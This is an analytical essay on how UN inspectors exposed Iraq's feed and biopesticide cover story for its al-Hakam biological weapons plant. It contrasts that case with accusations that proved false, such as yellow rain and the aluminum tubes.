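The feed project made little economic sense. Taha told inspectors that Iraq needed 200,000 to 250,000 tonnes of single-cell protein a year, but the plant produced only about 10 tonnes in 1993.

Iraq planned to expand beyond its small pilot line with a fermenter of 50 cubic meters, about a hundred times as large as the pilot line's. It expected the new fermenter to yield 500 tonnes a year, but meeting the national need would have taken at least 400 fermenters of that size. Taha said there were no definite plans beyond the first, and by the end of 1995 the building for it was a shell without doors, windows, water or electricity.

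Producers elsewhere had largely abandoned the process Iraq was trying to develop. In the 1960s, companies had invested in growing protein on petroleum products because they expected feed crop prices to rise. Better harvests kept prices down, and many of the plants closed in the 1980s. Iraq could have answered that a country struggling to import feed under sanctions may choose to make it at a loss. Taha did use a similar argument to explain why Iraq was building its own fermenters.

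The inspectors who examined the feed project received neither a commercial justification nor documents on the site's development. The lack of documents is harder to excuse than the lack of a commercial justification. From 1992 onward, the expansion of al-Hakam generated meeting minutes, timetables, progress reports and letters between at least half a dozen state enterprises. If Iraq had planned a feed plant in 1988, it should have been able to find similar papers from that time. The war could have destroyed them, but al-Hakam had not been bombed.

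Biopesticide had a better business case than animal feed. Taha put the national need at 800 tonnes a year, and two planned fermenters of 5 cubic meters would have produced about 1,000. Iraq expected that sales from one such line could cover the annual cost of the whole site. However, Iraq first mentioned biopesticide in December 1992, and the plant had no plausible commercial plan for animal feed, its supposed purpose from the start.

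### How the inspectors disagreed

The first inspectors, who visited al-Hakam in September 1991, reported several features that seemed strange for a feed plant, including its isolation and air defenses. They suggested that Iraq might have planned the site as the next stage of its weapons program. An outside laboratory tested samples from the equipment and found no weapons agents, which left the inspectors without proof.

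UNSCOM then made only one limited inspection of al-Hakam in 1992 and one in 1993. In those two years the plant acquired most of its civilian products and customers. Many of the products looked convincing. According to an article from the Middle East Policy Council, those Iraq presented to the UN as proof were professionally made.

In April 1994, a 21-person team led by Volker Beck of Germany visited 30 biological sites in Iraq to prepare for regular monitoring. *Iraq and Chemical & Biological Warfare* (Guthrie and Robinson, 2007) summarizes the team's internal report, drawing on a book by Tim Trevan, a former UNSCOM official. The report recommended further monitoring but concluded that al-Hakam could not be used to make biological weapons because it lacked proper containment, the barriers and air filters that keep dangerous microbes away from workers and neighbors. It also concluded that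 UNSCOM now knew everything important about Iraq's biological work. Trevan recalls that these conclusions infuriated some members of the team and UNSCOM's biological weapons analysts.

The same report cleared a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at al-Dawrah, where Iraq had made botulinum toxin in 1990. Unlike al-Hakam, this plant was built by a foreign company to make vaccines, and the weapons program used it later. Inspectors saw no changes to the original design and took this as a sign of innocence.

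The argument that al-Hakam was not a weapons plant because it lacked containment equipment assumed that a government would protect its weapons workers. American analysts had made a similar mistake about Vozrozhdeniye Island, when they doubted that the Soviet Union would test weapons so close to people's homes. If a government is willing to take such risks, missing safety equipment is only weak evidence that it has no weapons program.

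The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, describes a thorough review in which UNSCOM tried to account for Iraq's equipment and growth medium. That autumn, the review strengthened some analysts' suspicion that al-Hakam had made weapons agents.

Even so, a team that visited in February 1995 was divided. The Christian Science Monitor reports that French and Russian inspectors thought a weapons plant would have needed a sophisticated ventilation system. American and British inspectors thought Iraq wanted them to reason that way. Jonathan Tucker, an American on the team, believed Iraq had deliberately endangered its workers to avoid leaving an obvious sign.

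Tucker was right that the plant lacked containment, but haste and an embargo explain this at least as well as deliberate deception does. Iraq had ordered filtered ventilation for the laboratories but lost the delivery to the embargo after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The production sheds were built hastily, and their designs had never included containment.

National politics may have hardened these positions. Victor Mizin, a Russian who worked for UNSCOM at the time, said that his government had been assuring others that Iraq had no biological weapons, and that it felt let down when Iraq confessed.

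### Iraq's admission and its motive

In July 1995, under pressure over the missing growth medium, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents in bulk at al-Hakam. It denied having put them into weapons until Hussein Kamel defected in August. According to UNMOVIC's *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials*, Iraq explained that in 1991 it had decided to hide the extent of the program and remove the evidence, but keep the remaining facilities, equipment and materials.

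Iraq also admitted in 1995 that the single-cell protein work was a cover story. It was meant to hide the weapons program, save the buildings and equipment from destruction, and preserve the staff's technical skills. Iraq took the idea from Taji because the old results there let it produce something credible quickly.

UNMOVIC concluded that the biopesticide was also meant as cover, and thought Iraq probably added it because inspectors doubted the feed story. Several sources told the Iraq Survey Group (2004) that the pesticide work provided cover for the plant's equipment and capability. The work was also useful practice, because growing a harmless bacterium requires much of the same technology as growing a dangerous one.

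Iraq also had reasons to slant this confession. It had admitted to the past program but still wanted sanctions lifted, so it needed the UN to believe that it had kept a factory without resuming weapons work. Later evidence supports Iraq on that point. UNSCOM, UNMOVIC and the Iraq Survey Group all looked for signs that Iraq had made biological weapons after 1991 and found none.

UNMOVIC also raised the possibility that Iraq intended al-Hakam to make civilian goods and switch to weapons agents when it wanted them. It compared the plant with the chemical weapons complex near Samarra, which could also make fertilizers and pesticides. The largest fermenter from Taji had already been used for a feed project, then for the weapons program, then for a feed project again.

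The timing of some later work fits this suggestion. In June 1995 Iraqi officials went abroad to discuss buying a complete single-cell protein factory. A deputy head of the Military Industrial Commission approved further cooperation in August, a month after the admission, and Iraq invited the foreign specialists to Baghdad at the end of September. By then the feed story could no longer hide what Iraq had done at al-Hakam in 1989 and 1990.

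The officials may have been continuing a project that nobody had canceled, or they may have hoped that a working feed plant would still escape demolition. UNMOVIC cites no Iraqi document that planned for the plant to alternate between feed and weapons, and the poor economics of the feed make such a plan less likely. The evidence better supports the cover story as the motive. Iraq could have had both motives, though, because a government that wanted to keep a weapons plant ready for years would have needed other work for its staff.

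The difference had little practical effect for UNSCOM, since either way Iraq was preserving a factory it had built for weapons. In December 1995, UNSCOM ordered all activity at al-Hakam to stop. In the summer of 1996, Iraq demolished the whole complex under UN supervision, including the unfinished building for the feed fermenter.

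## How the al-Hakam explanation was refuted

The evidence that did most to discredit the feed story came from a purchase that Iraq said was unrelated to al-Hakam. In 1988 an import office in Baghdad bought nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium, which Iraq said was for hospitals. UNSCOM could find only about 22 tonnes, and Iraq could not credibly account for the other 17.

### How UNSCOM drew up the balance

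UNSCOM tried to draw up a material balance for each type of weapon. Inspectors could count what remained, but they needed sources outside Iraq to learn what had come in, because Iraq's biological declarations changed from one version to the next and sometimes contradicted each other.

The companies that had sold Iraq the goods were an obvious source of evidence. Sellers keep orders and invoices to get paid, and those from 1988 were written before anyone had asked Iraq to account for its purchases. The airport's wind readings at Sverdlovsk were likewise routine records that predated any demand for an explanation. But UNSCOM had to approach the companies' governments. According to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, most were reluctant at first because the information was sensitive and could embarrass them, but they became more willing as they learned to trust UNSCOM's discretion.

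According to FAS, UNSCOM's review in autumn 1994 combined what these governments had supplied with the results of its inspections and its talks with Iraqi officials. The Iraq Inquiry records that UNSCOM confronted Iraq with its findings in February 1995. Because UNSCOM was discreet and did not name the companies that sold the medium in its published account of the balance, outsiders could not check the figures with them. But Iraq itself acknowledged the 1988 purchase, and the dispute was about why it had bought the medium and what had happened to it.

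The buyer was the Technical and Scientific Materials Import Division (TSMID), officially part of Iraq's Ministry of Trade. UNMOVIC quotes a January 1986 directive that TSMID "will be the civilian cover" for the Technical Research Centre, which took over the biological weapons program the following year. TSMID's staff belonged to the center. UNMOVIC's source for the directive is the papers of Iraq's 1997 declaration, so the inspectors may not have seen it in 1995. Without it, it was plausible that TSMID, which claimed to buy scientific supplies for the whole government, was also buying for hospitals.

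### Enough medium for 195 years

UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (10 April 1995) gives the figures. The last column below divides each amount by 200 kg a year, the upper limit of Iraq's declared hospital use, so it understates how long the medium would have lasted.

| Growth medium | Amount | Years of hospital use |
|---|---|---|
| Imported by TSMID in 1988 | Nearly 39 tonnes | About 195 |
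| Found in store | About 22 tonnes | About 110 |
| Missing | About 17 tonnes | About 85 |
| The most that hospitals could use in five years | 1 tonne | 5 |

The manufacturer guaranteed the medium for four to five years. Hospitals would have used at most one tonne in that time, leaving 38 tonnes to expire. The purchase made no sense for hospitals, so Iraq would have had to explain it even if inspectors had found every drum unopened. The missing 17 tonnes suggested that somebody had grown bacteria in bulk, not just planned to.

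UNSCOM complained that Iraq's figures for hospital use were imprecise and kept changing. Poor record-keeping might have made them wrong by a factor of two or three, but not by the factor of at least 14 that the hospital explanation requires. To use 39 tonnes in five years, hospitals would have needed 7.8 tonnes a year, 39 times the declared maximum. To use only the missing 17 tonnes in the six years from 1989, they would have needed 14 times the declared maximum.

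### Testing Iraq's replies

Iraq first replied that the purchase had been a one-off mistake. One version of this claim is more plausible than it sounds. Hospital laboratories use very little medium at a time, and it spoils quickly once opened, so manufacturers normally sell it to them in packages of 0.1 to 1 kg. TSMID's medium came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. A clerk who meant to order 390 one-kilogram jars, about two years' supply, but ordered 390 hundred-kilogram drums instead would have bought 39 tonnes. A single slip could therefore explain both the quantity and the packaging.

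A clerk's confusion of jars with drums could not explain the choice of products, because the order should still have matched what the hospitals asked for. TSMID bought only a few of the many types of medium that hospitals need, and none of the ones they used most. The types it did buy were suitable for growing the bacteria that cause anthrax and botulism, which Iraq had declared studying in its small military research program.

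UNSCOM had information that Iraq bought more medium in 1989 and 1990, and it found evidence in Iraq of additional supplies in large packages. Meanwhile the Ministry of Health, the supposed customer, kept buying normal small amounts through its own import division. It bought a few kilograms of two particular media only months after TSMID had bought 2¼ tonnes of the same two. If the ministry had received TSMID's medium and sent it out to hospitals, as Iraq also said, its own buyers should have heard about it, even though one office in a large bureaucracy may not know what another has ordered.

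Iraq said that numerous hospitals had received the missing 17 tonnes of medium in 1989, in the original drums, and that riots after the Gulf War had destroyed all of it, together with the documents on its distribution, storage and use. Uprisings did break out in much of Iraq in March 1991, and crowds could well have wrecked hospital storerooms. But 17 tonnes would have filled between 170 and 680 drums, and a single drum of the largest size held enough to supply all of Iraq's hospitals for at least half a year. A hospital that opened one would have had to throw most of it away.

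Iraq said the medium had gone only to regions that had riots, which excluded Baghdad. If so, the officials who distributed it in 1989 happened to choose only places where riots would break out two years later. If they chose six regions independently and half the country later rioted, the chance of this would be about one in sixty. If four-fifths of the country rioted, the chance would be about one in four, so the coincidence does not by itself discredit Iraq's account. It is harder to see why anyone supplying the nation's hospital laboratories would leave out the capital.

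Iraq made no attempt to resupply the hospitals after the riots, which also counts against the story. The hospitals had supposedly lost their stock, and Iraq still had 22 tonnes of the same medium, much of it in good condition. The simplest explanation is that the hospitals never had the drums.

Iraq produced documents that appeared to show that a Ministry of Health store had received the medium and sent some of it to regional health centers. Iraq later admitted that someone had "recreated" these papers and said that the originals were destroyed, misplaced or lost. An official who has lost his files may legitimately reconstruct them from memory if he says so when he hands them over, but Iraq said so only afterward. These documents were the only paper evidence that the medium had reached the health service, and without them the claim depended entirely on Iraq's word.

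### From the missing medium to al-Hakam

UNSCOM had disproved the hospital story but had not yet shown who used the medium, or where. Iraq had other places that grew bacteria in quantity, including a veterinary vaccine company that made an anthrax vaccine for livestock. Iraq might have done better to say that the missing medium had gone into animal vaccines, a legitimate use that requires much more medium than hospital tests. But it would then have needed matching production records, and inspectors had been visiting its vaccine plants since 1991. UNMOVIC reports that Iraq did use the veterinary company in the concealment, by moving growth medium there from al-Hakam.

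Other purchases by TSMID were further evidence of a weapons program. When UNSCOM confronted it with evidence, Iraq acknowledged that TSMID had bought four filling machines in 1989. It said they were for a biopesticide project at Salman Pak, where it had never declared any such work, and that bombing had destroyed them during the war. It could not produce any scrap from the machines. Iraq had earlier said that staff moved all the equipment out of Salman Pak before the bombing and that none of it was lost. The two statements contradicted each other, so UNSCOM could tell without outside information that at least one was false.

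A dryer bought the same year, supposedly for the same project, had a specification better suited to weapons work than to pesticide. A foreign supplier also confirmed that TSMID had tried to order virulent strains of anthrax, which Iraq denied. A buyer might choose the wrong dryer through ignorance, but an attempt to order named strains is much harder to explain innocently, and the supplier had no evident reason to invent it.

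Al-Hakam was the obvious place to look for the missing medium. It had large fermenters, and Iraq had no papers from its construction showing that it was meant for feed. By 1995 it was one of the most closely watched factories in Iraq, with 16 UN cameras at three points on the site. The cameras recorded yeast and pesticide production but could not show what the fermenters had held in 1990. To find that out, the inspectors had to rely on things that had not changed since the plant was built and on records held outside Iraq.

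In May 1995 al-Hakam held more than 400 kg of one bacterial growth medium. UNMOVIC judged that the type and amount of medium there did not fit the production of single-cell protein. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because the plant was growing bacteria for pesticide by then. However, Iraq said it grew those bacteria on whey and a by-product of maize processing.

### What the buildings showed

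Volker Beck's team had cleared al-Hakam because it lacked containment. A year later, UNSCOM drew the opposite conclusion from the original design, which included many costly features for working with toxic or infectious material. The strongest evidence was in a building that Iraq called an animal house, where fine filters were planned for both the incoming and outgoing air.

Iraq said the filters prevented the spread of animal diseases. This is a reasonable explanation for filtering the incoming air, since an outbreak among the test chickens would ruin a feeding trial, but a poor one for filtering the outgoing air unless someone expects the animals inside to carry something dangerous. Iraq also denied at the time that it had ordered filtered ventilation for the laboratories, although a prospective supplier had told UNSCOM of the order. When UNSCOM asked for the ventilation plan of that building,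 Iraq said that particular page had been lost.

The layout was also odd for a feed factory. Such a factory moves large volumes of cheap material between stages, so its builders have good reason to put the stages close together, but al-Hakam's three groups of buildings were scattered across a site of 18 square kilometers. According to Iraq's later statements, recorded in UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (October 1995), the designers based the layout on Iraq's chemical weapons complex near Samarra, where the buildings stood well apart and research was separate from production. They also copied some of its architecture.

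The site was also a strange choice for a feed plant because trucks had to bring in all the raw material, including beer waste, whey and petroleum products. The petrochemical complex at Latifiyah, which Iraq had falsely given as the delivery address for the foreign fermenters, would have been a better site because it had raw material nearby and already had the necessary services.

Iraq had put a false location on an end-user certificate, a document in which a buyer tells the exporting country who will use the goods and where. It also named the wrong organization as the manager, and gave similar false information when it imported spare parts. The false address suggests that Iraq did not want a visiting technician to see something at al-Hakam. A country with a bad reputation might also lie on such a form to get an export license for an innocent factory, but Iraq had already told the supplier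 the feed story, and hiding the address would have gained it little if that story had been true.

Iraq told UNSCOM that it had intended al-Hakam to be one of the world's largest single-cell protein plants, yet it could not produce any public announcement of the project. Iraq's government was secretive about much else, but governments usually want farmers to know about plans to make them less dependent on imported feed.

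The Military Industrial Commission, rather than the Ministry of Agriculture, controlled the feed project. UNMOVIC found this puzzling, but it is the weakest point against the feed explanation, because the commission also led Iraq's effort to build its own fermenters and so had engineers the agriculture ministry probably lacked.

The planned output of 500 tonnes a year, against a stated need of at least 200,000, was a more serious problem. UNSCOM doubted even the 500 tonnes because nobody at the plant had developed the process beyond a 450-liter fermenter. Iraq answered that it eventually hoped for about 10,000 cubic meters of fermenters, and a state design office did have a 500-cubic-meter system on its project list in October 1992. Real industries also start with pilot plants. But these expansion plans date from after the first inspection, so they cannot show what al-Hakam's builders intended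 in 1988.

UNMOVIC also noticed that, in the part of the plant that did produce feed, the staff used fermenters to recover yeast from beer waste, although they needed only ordinary tanks. They probably did this because the fermenters were already there, set up for another product, but this doesn't show what that product was.

### The pesticide that did not work

In June 1995 UNSCOM took 27 samples of al-Hakam's biopesticide from nine points in the production process and sent them to outside laboratories. The insect-killing bacterium was present at all nine points. It kills with a protein that it can make only if it has a particular gene. The laboratories found that gene in only one unusual colony, grown from the finished product. Everything else they tested lacked the gene and would have been useless as a pesticide.

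This looks like proof of a sham, but UNMOVIC later proposed an innocent explanation. A factory that only pretends to make pesticide doesn't need one that works, and its managers might even prefer the harmless version. However, some strains of the bacterium are unstable and can lose the gene while growing, and the one good colony showed that a working strain had been present at some stage. UNSCOM could have settled the question by testing the original stock from which each batch was grown, but it took no samples of it.

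Iraq's own records give this explanation some support. Many of the batches that al-Hakam sent to the Tuwaitha research center for testing failed. In a report of 15 July 1995, none of three batches killed even a quarter of the insect larvae. Managers running a fraud would have had little reason to keep sending their product to a laboratory that recorded its failures. But the Tuwaitha scientist said he never followed up the poor results with al-Hakam, which suggests nobody there depended on the pesticide's success.

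A plant using the pesticide purely as cover might produce such samples 60% of the time, and a badly run but honest one 30% of the time, which would make the samples only twice as likely if the pesticide was a cover. These figures are guesses, but a ratio near 2 seems about right for a failure that incompetence explains so well. The fineness of the powder also worried inspectors, and UNMOVIC later concluded that the clay mixed into it was the most likely cause.

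Whatever the reason the gene was missing, the finding played no part in Iraq's confession. UNSCOM took the samples only weeks before Iraq admitted production and never shared the results with Iraq.

### The order of the admissions

In March 1995 Iraq submitted a new version of its biological disclosure, which repeated the old claim of a small defensive research program. UNSCOM saw no point in starting to verify it. The balance was published on 10 April.

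Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, then offered a bargain to Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's executive chairman. He said Iraq cooperated with inspectors only to get sanctions lifted. According to UNSCOM's *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995), he wanted statements that the chemical, missile and nuclear files were closed and that monitoring was working. If the prospects for lifting sanctions then looked good, Iraq would address the biological question in late June. Until then, it refused even to discuss the subject with Ekeus's specialists.

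| Date in 1995 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 June | UNSCOM reports that most of the chemical and missile work is done, but that Iraq is blocking the biological work |
| 1 July | Iraq admits to an offensive program and to producing two agents in bulk at al-Hakam, but denies filling weapons |
| 17 July | Saddam Hussein threatens to end cooperation unless sanctions ease; his foreign minister soon sets a deadline of 31 August |
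| 4 August | Iraq submits a written disclosure that still denies filling weapons |
| 7 August | Hussein Kamel leaves Baghdad for Jordan |
| 14 August | Iraq withdraws the deadline |
| 17 August | Iraq admits filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents |
| 20 August | UNSCOM takes possession of a large cache of documents at a farm near Baghdad |

### Whether a defector exposed al-Hakam

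Thirty-seven days before Hussein Kamel left the country, Iraq admitted that al-Hakam had made weapons agents. Kamel, the general who had ordered the plant's construction, therefore could not have exposed it, although a common version of the story credits him with doing so. The admission was also public before he left. Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995), an Indian magazine article dated 30 July, reported it and mentioned the 17 tonnes of growth medium.

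Hussein Kamel's flight did prompt Iraq to disclose the rest. Within ten days, Iraq had admitted filling weapons and named more agents and sites. Ekeus had not yet spoken to Hussein Kamel, whom he met in Jordan on his way home from Baghdad, so Iraq was reacting to what the general might say. It had similarly declared al-Hakam in 1991 without knowing what earlier defectors had revealed.

Blaming the general, who had defected, also let Iraq change its story without admitting that the whole leadership had lied. Aziz told Ekeus on 17 August that the general had hidden the information without the knowledge of Iraq's senior leaders. This is hard to believe, because UNMOVIC attributes the decision to conceal the program to Iraq's most senior decision makers, and the government had admitted production in July, while the general was still in Baghdad.

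It is less clear how much UNSCOM knew on its own. In 1996 it wrote that its inspections and interviews had led it to an "unequivocal conclusion" that Iraq had produced biological weapons and had built al-Hakam for them. The Iraq Inquiry quotes this passage immediately before its account of the confrontation of February 1995. But in its reports from April and June 1995, UNSCOM was more cautious, and described only a "high risk" that Iraq had used its purchases to make agents. Ekeus may have softened the public wording to keep the talks going. UNSCOM may also have remembered its conclusion as firmer than it was once Iraq had confirmed it, especially since a team that visited in February 1995 had been divided over the plant.

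UNSCOM's *Tenth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (December 1995) says that the information from the general's defection confirmed what UNSCOM had long believed, but that without it the inspectors would have needed considerable time to establish the same facts. In 1999 UNSCOM still divided its disarmament work into the periods before and after the defection, largely because of the documents that followed it. Those documents mattered a great deal for the history of the whole program, but the question about al-Hakam had by then been answered.

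### Evidence and the hope of sanctions relief

UNSCOM stated that Iraq had made its July admission "under the pressure of the evidence" (United Nations, 1996), though it had an interest in saying so. Aziz had given Ekeus a different reason on 30 June, telling him that Iraq had found enough that was positive in the latest report to take up the biological question. On this account, Iraq confessed because it saw a prospect of selling oil again.

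The timing doesn't settle the matter, because two things changed in the same few months. UNSCOM published the balance and received further documents from supplier governments, and it also nearly finished its work on missiles and chemical weapons. However, sanctions had been in force since 1990, and Iraq kept to the feed story for four years despite wanting them lifted. It gave up the story only when biological weapons had become the main obstacle to relief, and the growth medium was a large part of why UNSCOM kept pursuing the subject. If UNSCOM had accepted Iraq's explanation of al-Hakam, Iraq could have hoped for sanctions relief without confessing.

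What Iraq admitted is better evidence of why it confessed. It conceded that it had produced agents, which would account for the missing medium, but denied filling any weapons, for which UNSCOM had much less evidence. If Iraq had confessed only because it expected honesty to be rewarded, we would expect it to have told the whole story in July. Instead it admitted roughly what it could no longer credibly deny. The hope of relief probably determined when Iraq confessed, but the amount it admitted depended on the evidence against it.

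The draft disclosure that followed in July revealed a weakness in the method. UNSCOM had already published the exact amount of medium Iraq had to account for, and its experts strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its figures for agent production and medium use until they added up to that amount. A declaration that balances is therefore weak evidence of honesty if its author knew the total in advance. The inspectors would have learned more by keeping some of the suppliers' figures secret and comparing them with Iraq's declaration, though they could hardly have used secret figures to put public pressure on Iraq.

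A balance of imports also misses whatever a country makes at home. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq decided in the 1990s to develop its own growth medium, in part to get around sanctions, though it found no direct evidence that Iraq used this medium to grow anthrax after 1991. A balance can show a gap much more easily than it can show that nothing is left. In 1999 UNSCOM said that it could not present a biological balance because it had no firm figures for either side of it, which left open the question of remaining stocks. The April 1995 calculation worked because UNSCOM needed only a rough idea of what hospitals could use, and the gap was too wide for any reasonable correction to close.

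### The destruction of the plant

Resolution 687 required Iraq's biological weapons and weapons facilities to be destroyed, removed or disabled. In November 1995 Aziz accepted in principle that some destruction might be necessary but asked Ekeus to delay it as long as possible. UNSCOM sent a team to decide which buildings and equipment had contributed to the program.

The demolition took more than a month. Iraqi workers carried it out under a team of 20 people from seven countries, led by Terry Taylor of Britain and Owen Hammond of Australia. They used several tonnes of explosives to blow up every building, and removed the water, sewage and electrical systems. They also wrecked several hundred pieces of equipment and set them in concrete so that nobody could repair them. UNSCOM let Iraq keep some furniture, air conditioners, chillers and other dual-use items, and planned to tag the important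 ones and check how Iraq used them. It announced on 20 June 1996 that the work was complete. It left only the road system intact, so that inspectors could drive back and check that nobody was rebuilding.

UNSCOM also took samples from the site's dump that year. A laboratory had found no trace of weapons agents on al-Hakam's equipment in 1991, but the dump samples contained raised levels of anthrax spores. UNMOVIC had two laboratories analyze the samples in 2003, and the strain matched both the one Iraq had declared using for its weapons and anthrax DNA that UNMOVIC had recovered from two of the buried bombs.

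## Cases in which the innocent explanation was true

The explanations given for Sverdlovsk, Biopreparat and al-Hakam are well known because they were false and investigators exposed them. Studying only those three cases would therefore exaggerate how often a strange explanation from a secretive state is a lie. Most of the Iraqi sites that the UN monitored for biological work had played no significant part in the weapons program, as far as the inspectors knew. Governments have also made serious accusations that turned out to be wrong, sometimes against states that were lying about something else.

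### Yellow rain

In September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia. It accused Soviet-backed forces of spraying trichothecenes, poisons made by certain molds, on Khmer Rouge soldiers in Cambodia and on the Hmong, a highland people in Laos, many of whom had fought in an army that the CIA secretly recruited. Two State Department reports in 1982 listed about 400 attacks. Refugees most often described a yellow substance that fell like rain, and they handed over leaves and bark with yellow spots.

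When Haig spoke, the physical evidence was one sample of leaf and stem from Cambodia, which only one laboratory, at the University of Minnesota, had tested. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) quotes declassified memos in which an army intelligence analyst called it "ill-advised" to publish the result without further tests. A State Department official wanted to briefly withhold it from the press to secure "the maximum impact".

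Moscow denied the charge. Soviet scientists told the United Nations that American herbicides had let elephant grass spread in Vietnam, and that toxic mold had spread with it. This explanation was poor. A better one came from the accusers' own side in January 1982, when a scientist at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defense laboratory, examined a sample under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) reports that laboratories in several countries eventually examined at least 100 samples of the yellow material and found that every one was mainly pollen.

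American officials then argued that Soviet weapon makers had added the pollen so that victims would inhale the dried dust. An army analyst called it a "very clever mixture", although the dried spots did not tend to turn into dust. Accusers, like people defending a cover story, can revise their theory to accommodate evidence against it.

Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen in the spots came from plant families common in Southeast Asia. No two spots had the same mixture, even on a single leaf, though spots from one factory batch should have been alike. In April 1983 Thomas Seeley, a bee expert at Yale, heard a description of the spots and identified them as bee droppings. The pollen grains were empty husks, as they are after bees digest them. In March 1984, Seeley, Meselson and a Thai colleague watched wild honeybees in Thailand drop hundreds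 of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. The bees flew too high for people to see them easily.

The bees explained the samples but not the illnesses and deaths that refugees described. A joint State and Defense Department team spent three years in Thailand, starting in late 1983, checking those accounts. One man had claimed he saw attacks on a village "with his own eyes", but when the team asked how, he said others had told him. Three families from neighboring houses could not agree within four months on the date of an attack, although interviewers in 1979 had recorded exact days. A resistance leader had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos supposedly occurred but had never seen one. The team investigated 36 suspected attacks in seven months and found no clear medical evidence for any of them. Blast, smoke and exhaustion could explain the symptoms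 of the patients it examined.

The chemical evidence also weakened. The US Army's own laboratory tested 251 environmental samples and found no trichothecenes. British, French and Swedish laboratories found none either. The American and British laboratories both tested portions of the sample in which the Minnesota laboratory had reported the highest concentration.

### What defenders of the yellow rain charge maintain

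In *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* (2007), Katz and Singer reviewed 8,529 pages of declassified documents and concluded that someone had used chemical or toxin weapons. They could not identify the agent or who was responsible, and they acknowledged that there is no definitive proof. They pointed out that bee droppings cannot explain 69 alleged attacks in Afghanistan, or the quarter of all reports that did not involve an air attack. They also found that more than 60% of refugee reports from 1979 to 1982 were consistent with other intelligence, such as known battles and flights.

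The match between the poison reports and battles is weaker evidence than it seems, because frightened people who blamed poison for the effects of ordinary bombing would also have reported it where bombing took place. Katz and Singer sorted the evidence into 12 groups and scored ten of them separately, but several of these, including the interviews and much of the attack data, depended on the same refugees. They had tested the method on Sverdlovsk, Sherlock Holmes stories and episodes of the television series *Law and Order*, and it gave the right answer each time, but those answers were already known.

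Their best evidence is the blood and urine tests, which are useful only if people who had not been attacked tested negative. Meselson and Robinson cite a 1987 report by a military intelligence employee that lists 24 positives among 146 people who had not been attacked, or 16%. In Minnesota's published results, nearly 40% of the samples from alleged victims were positive. On those figures, an alleged victim was only about 2.4 times as likely to test positive as someone who had not been attacked, and moldy food could have caused some of the positives.

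Katz and Singer, however, report that all the comparison samples were negative and that 26 of 146 alleged victims were positive. The two accounts use 146 for opposite groups, so one of them may have mislabeled the same people. Nobody can repeat the tests because the samples no longer exist. The timing also counts against an attack. In an army experiment on monkeys, the toxin's main breakdown product disappeared from the blood so fast that a test was useful for only about six hours, but many refugees gave samples weeks after the alleged attacks.

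Neither side is neutral. Meselson led the criticism of Washington's charge that the yellow material was a Soviet toxin weapon, and Katz was a consultant to the State Department's office on biological weapons. Tucker (2001), who had inspected al-Hakam for UNSCOM, considered the matter unresolved and suggested that the attackers might have used an unknown incapacitating chemical. He also reported that three of the original intelligence analysts stood by their conclusions. Some use of an irritant is hard to rule out, and Meselson and Robinson accept that forces in the region used riot-control agents, but the evidence for a Soviet toxin weapon has collapsed.

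The US government was still repeating the yellow rain charge in 1987 and never withdrew it. In 1994 three army scientists called the affair "a prime example of how not to conduct an investigation". During the same years, the government was also making a largely correct accusation about Sverdlovsk, and its record on yellow rain gave scientists a reason to distrust that one too.

### The aluminum tubes

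In 2000 Iraq ordered 60,000 high-strength aluminum tubes through a company in Jordan, according to *Iraqi aluminum tubes*, an encyclopedia article. A shipment reached Jordan in 2001 but went no further. American officials suspected that the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that can enrich uranium for bombs. That November the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the tubes would let Iraq build a working set of centrifuges in five to seven years. In September 2002 the White House presented the tubes as evidence of a nuclear weapons program.

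Iraq said its aluminum tubes were for artillery rockets. The US Department of Energy, whose laboratories employed the government's centrifuge specialists, judged this the more likely use. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed, in a dissent reproduced in Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?* The New York Times later reported that the theory that the tubes were for uranium centrifuges had begun with a junior CIA analyst in April 2001, and that White House staff had heard about the specialists' doubts almost a year before publicizing the theory.

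The specialists based their case on details that others could check. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as tubes Iraq had bought for rockets in the 1980s, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq’s Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented*. Before 1991, Iraq had tested much better centrifuges than anyone could have built with these tubes. A centrifuge plant would also have needed hundreds of thousands of other specialized parts, which Iraq showed no sign of trying to buy.

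Iraq said its aluminum tubes were for 81 mm rockets, and they matched that explanation closely, unlike its purchase of growth medium, which had not matched its stated purpose in amount or type. The Washington Post reported in January 2003, before the war, that UN inspectors had reached a finding consistent with Iraq's account of the tubes. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the rockets were the best explanation.

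Iraq's buyer had nevertheless lied. According to a book passage quoted by National Review, he tried to get the shipment released by saying the tubes were for race car parts in Lebanon. Sanctions barred Iraq from acquiring the tubes for any purpose, so he had a reason to lie even if they were for rockets. According to the same passage, all the American agencies agreed that the tubes could be modified for centrifuges. That was true, but like the fermenters in a brewery, it was evidence of what Iraq could make and only weak evidence of what it planned to make.

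### The trailers

Before the war, an Iraqi chemical engineer had claimed that Iraq had built seven mobile units for making biological agents and that three had begun production. There was some reason for suspicion, because in 1987 a senior official had suggested a transportable plant to Rihab Taha, who later ran al-Hakam, though she preferred a fixed one. When coalition forces found two trailers carrying tanks and pipes in northern Iraq in April and May 2003, military experts at first thought one was part of a mobile weapons plant.

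Staff at al-Kindi, a state company in Mosul, said the trailers made hydrogen. The army would have used the gas to fill weather balloons for its artillery units. A second group of experts thought the equipment might suit either purpose.

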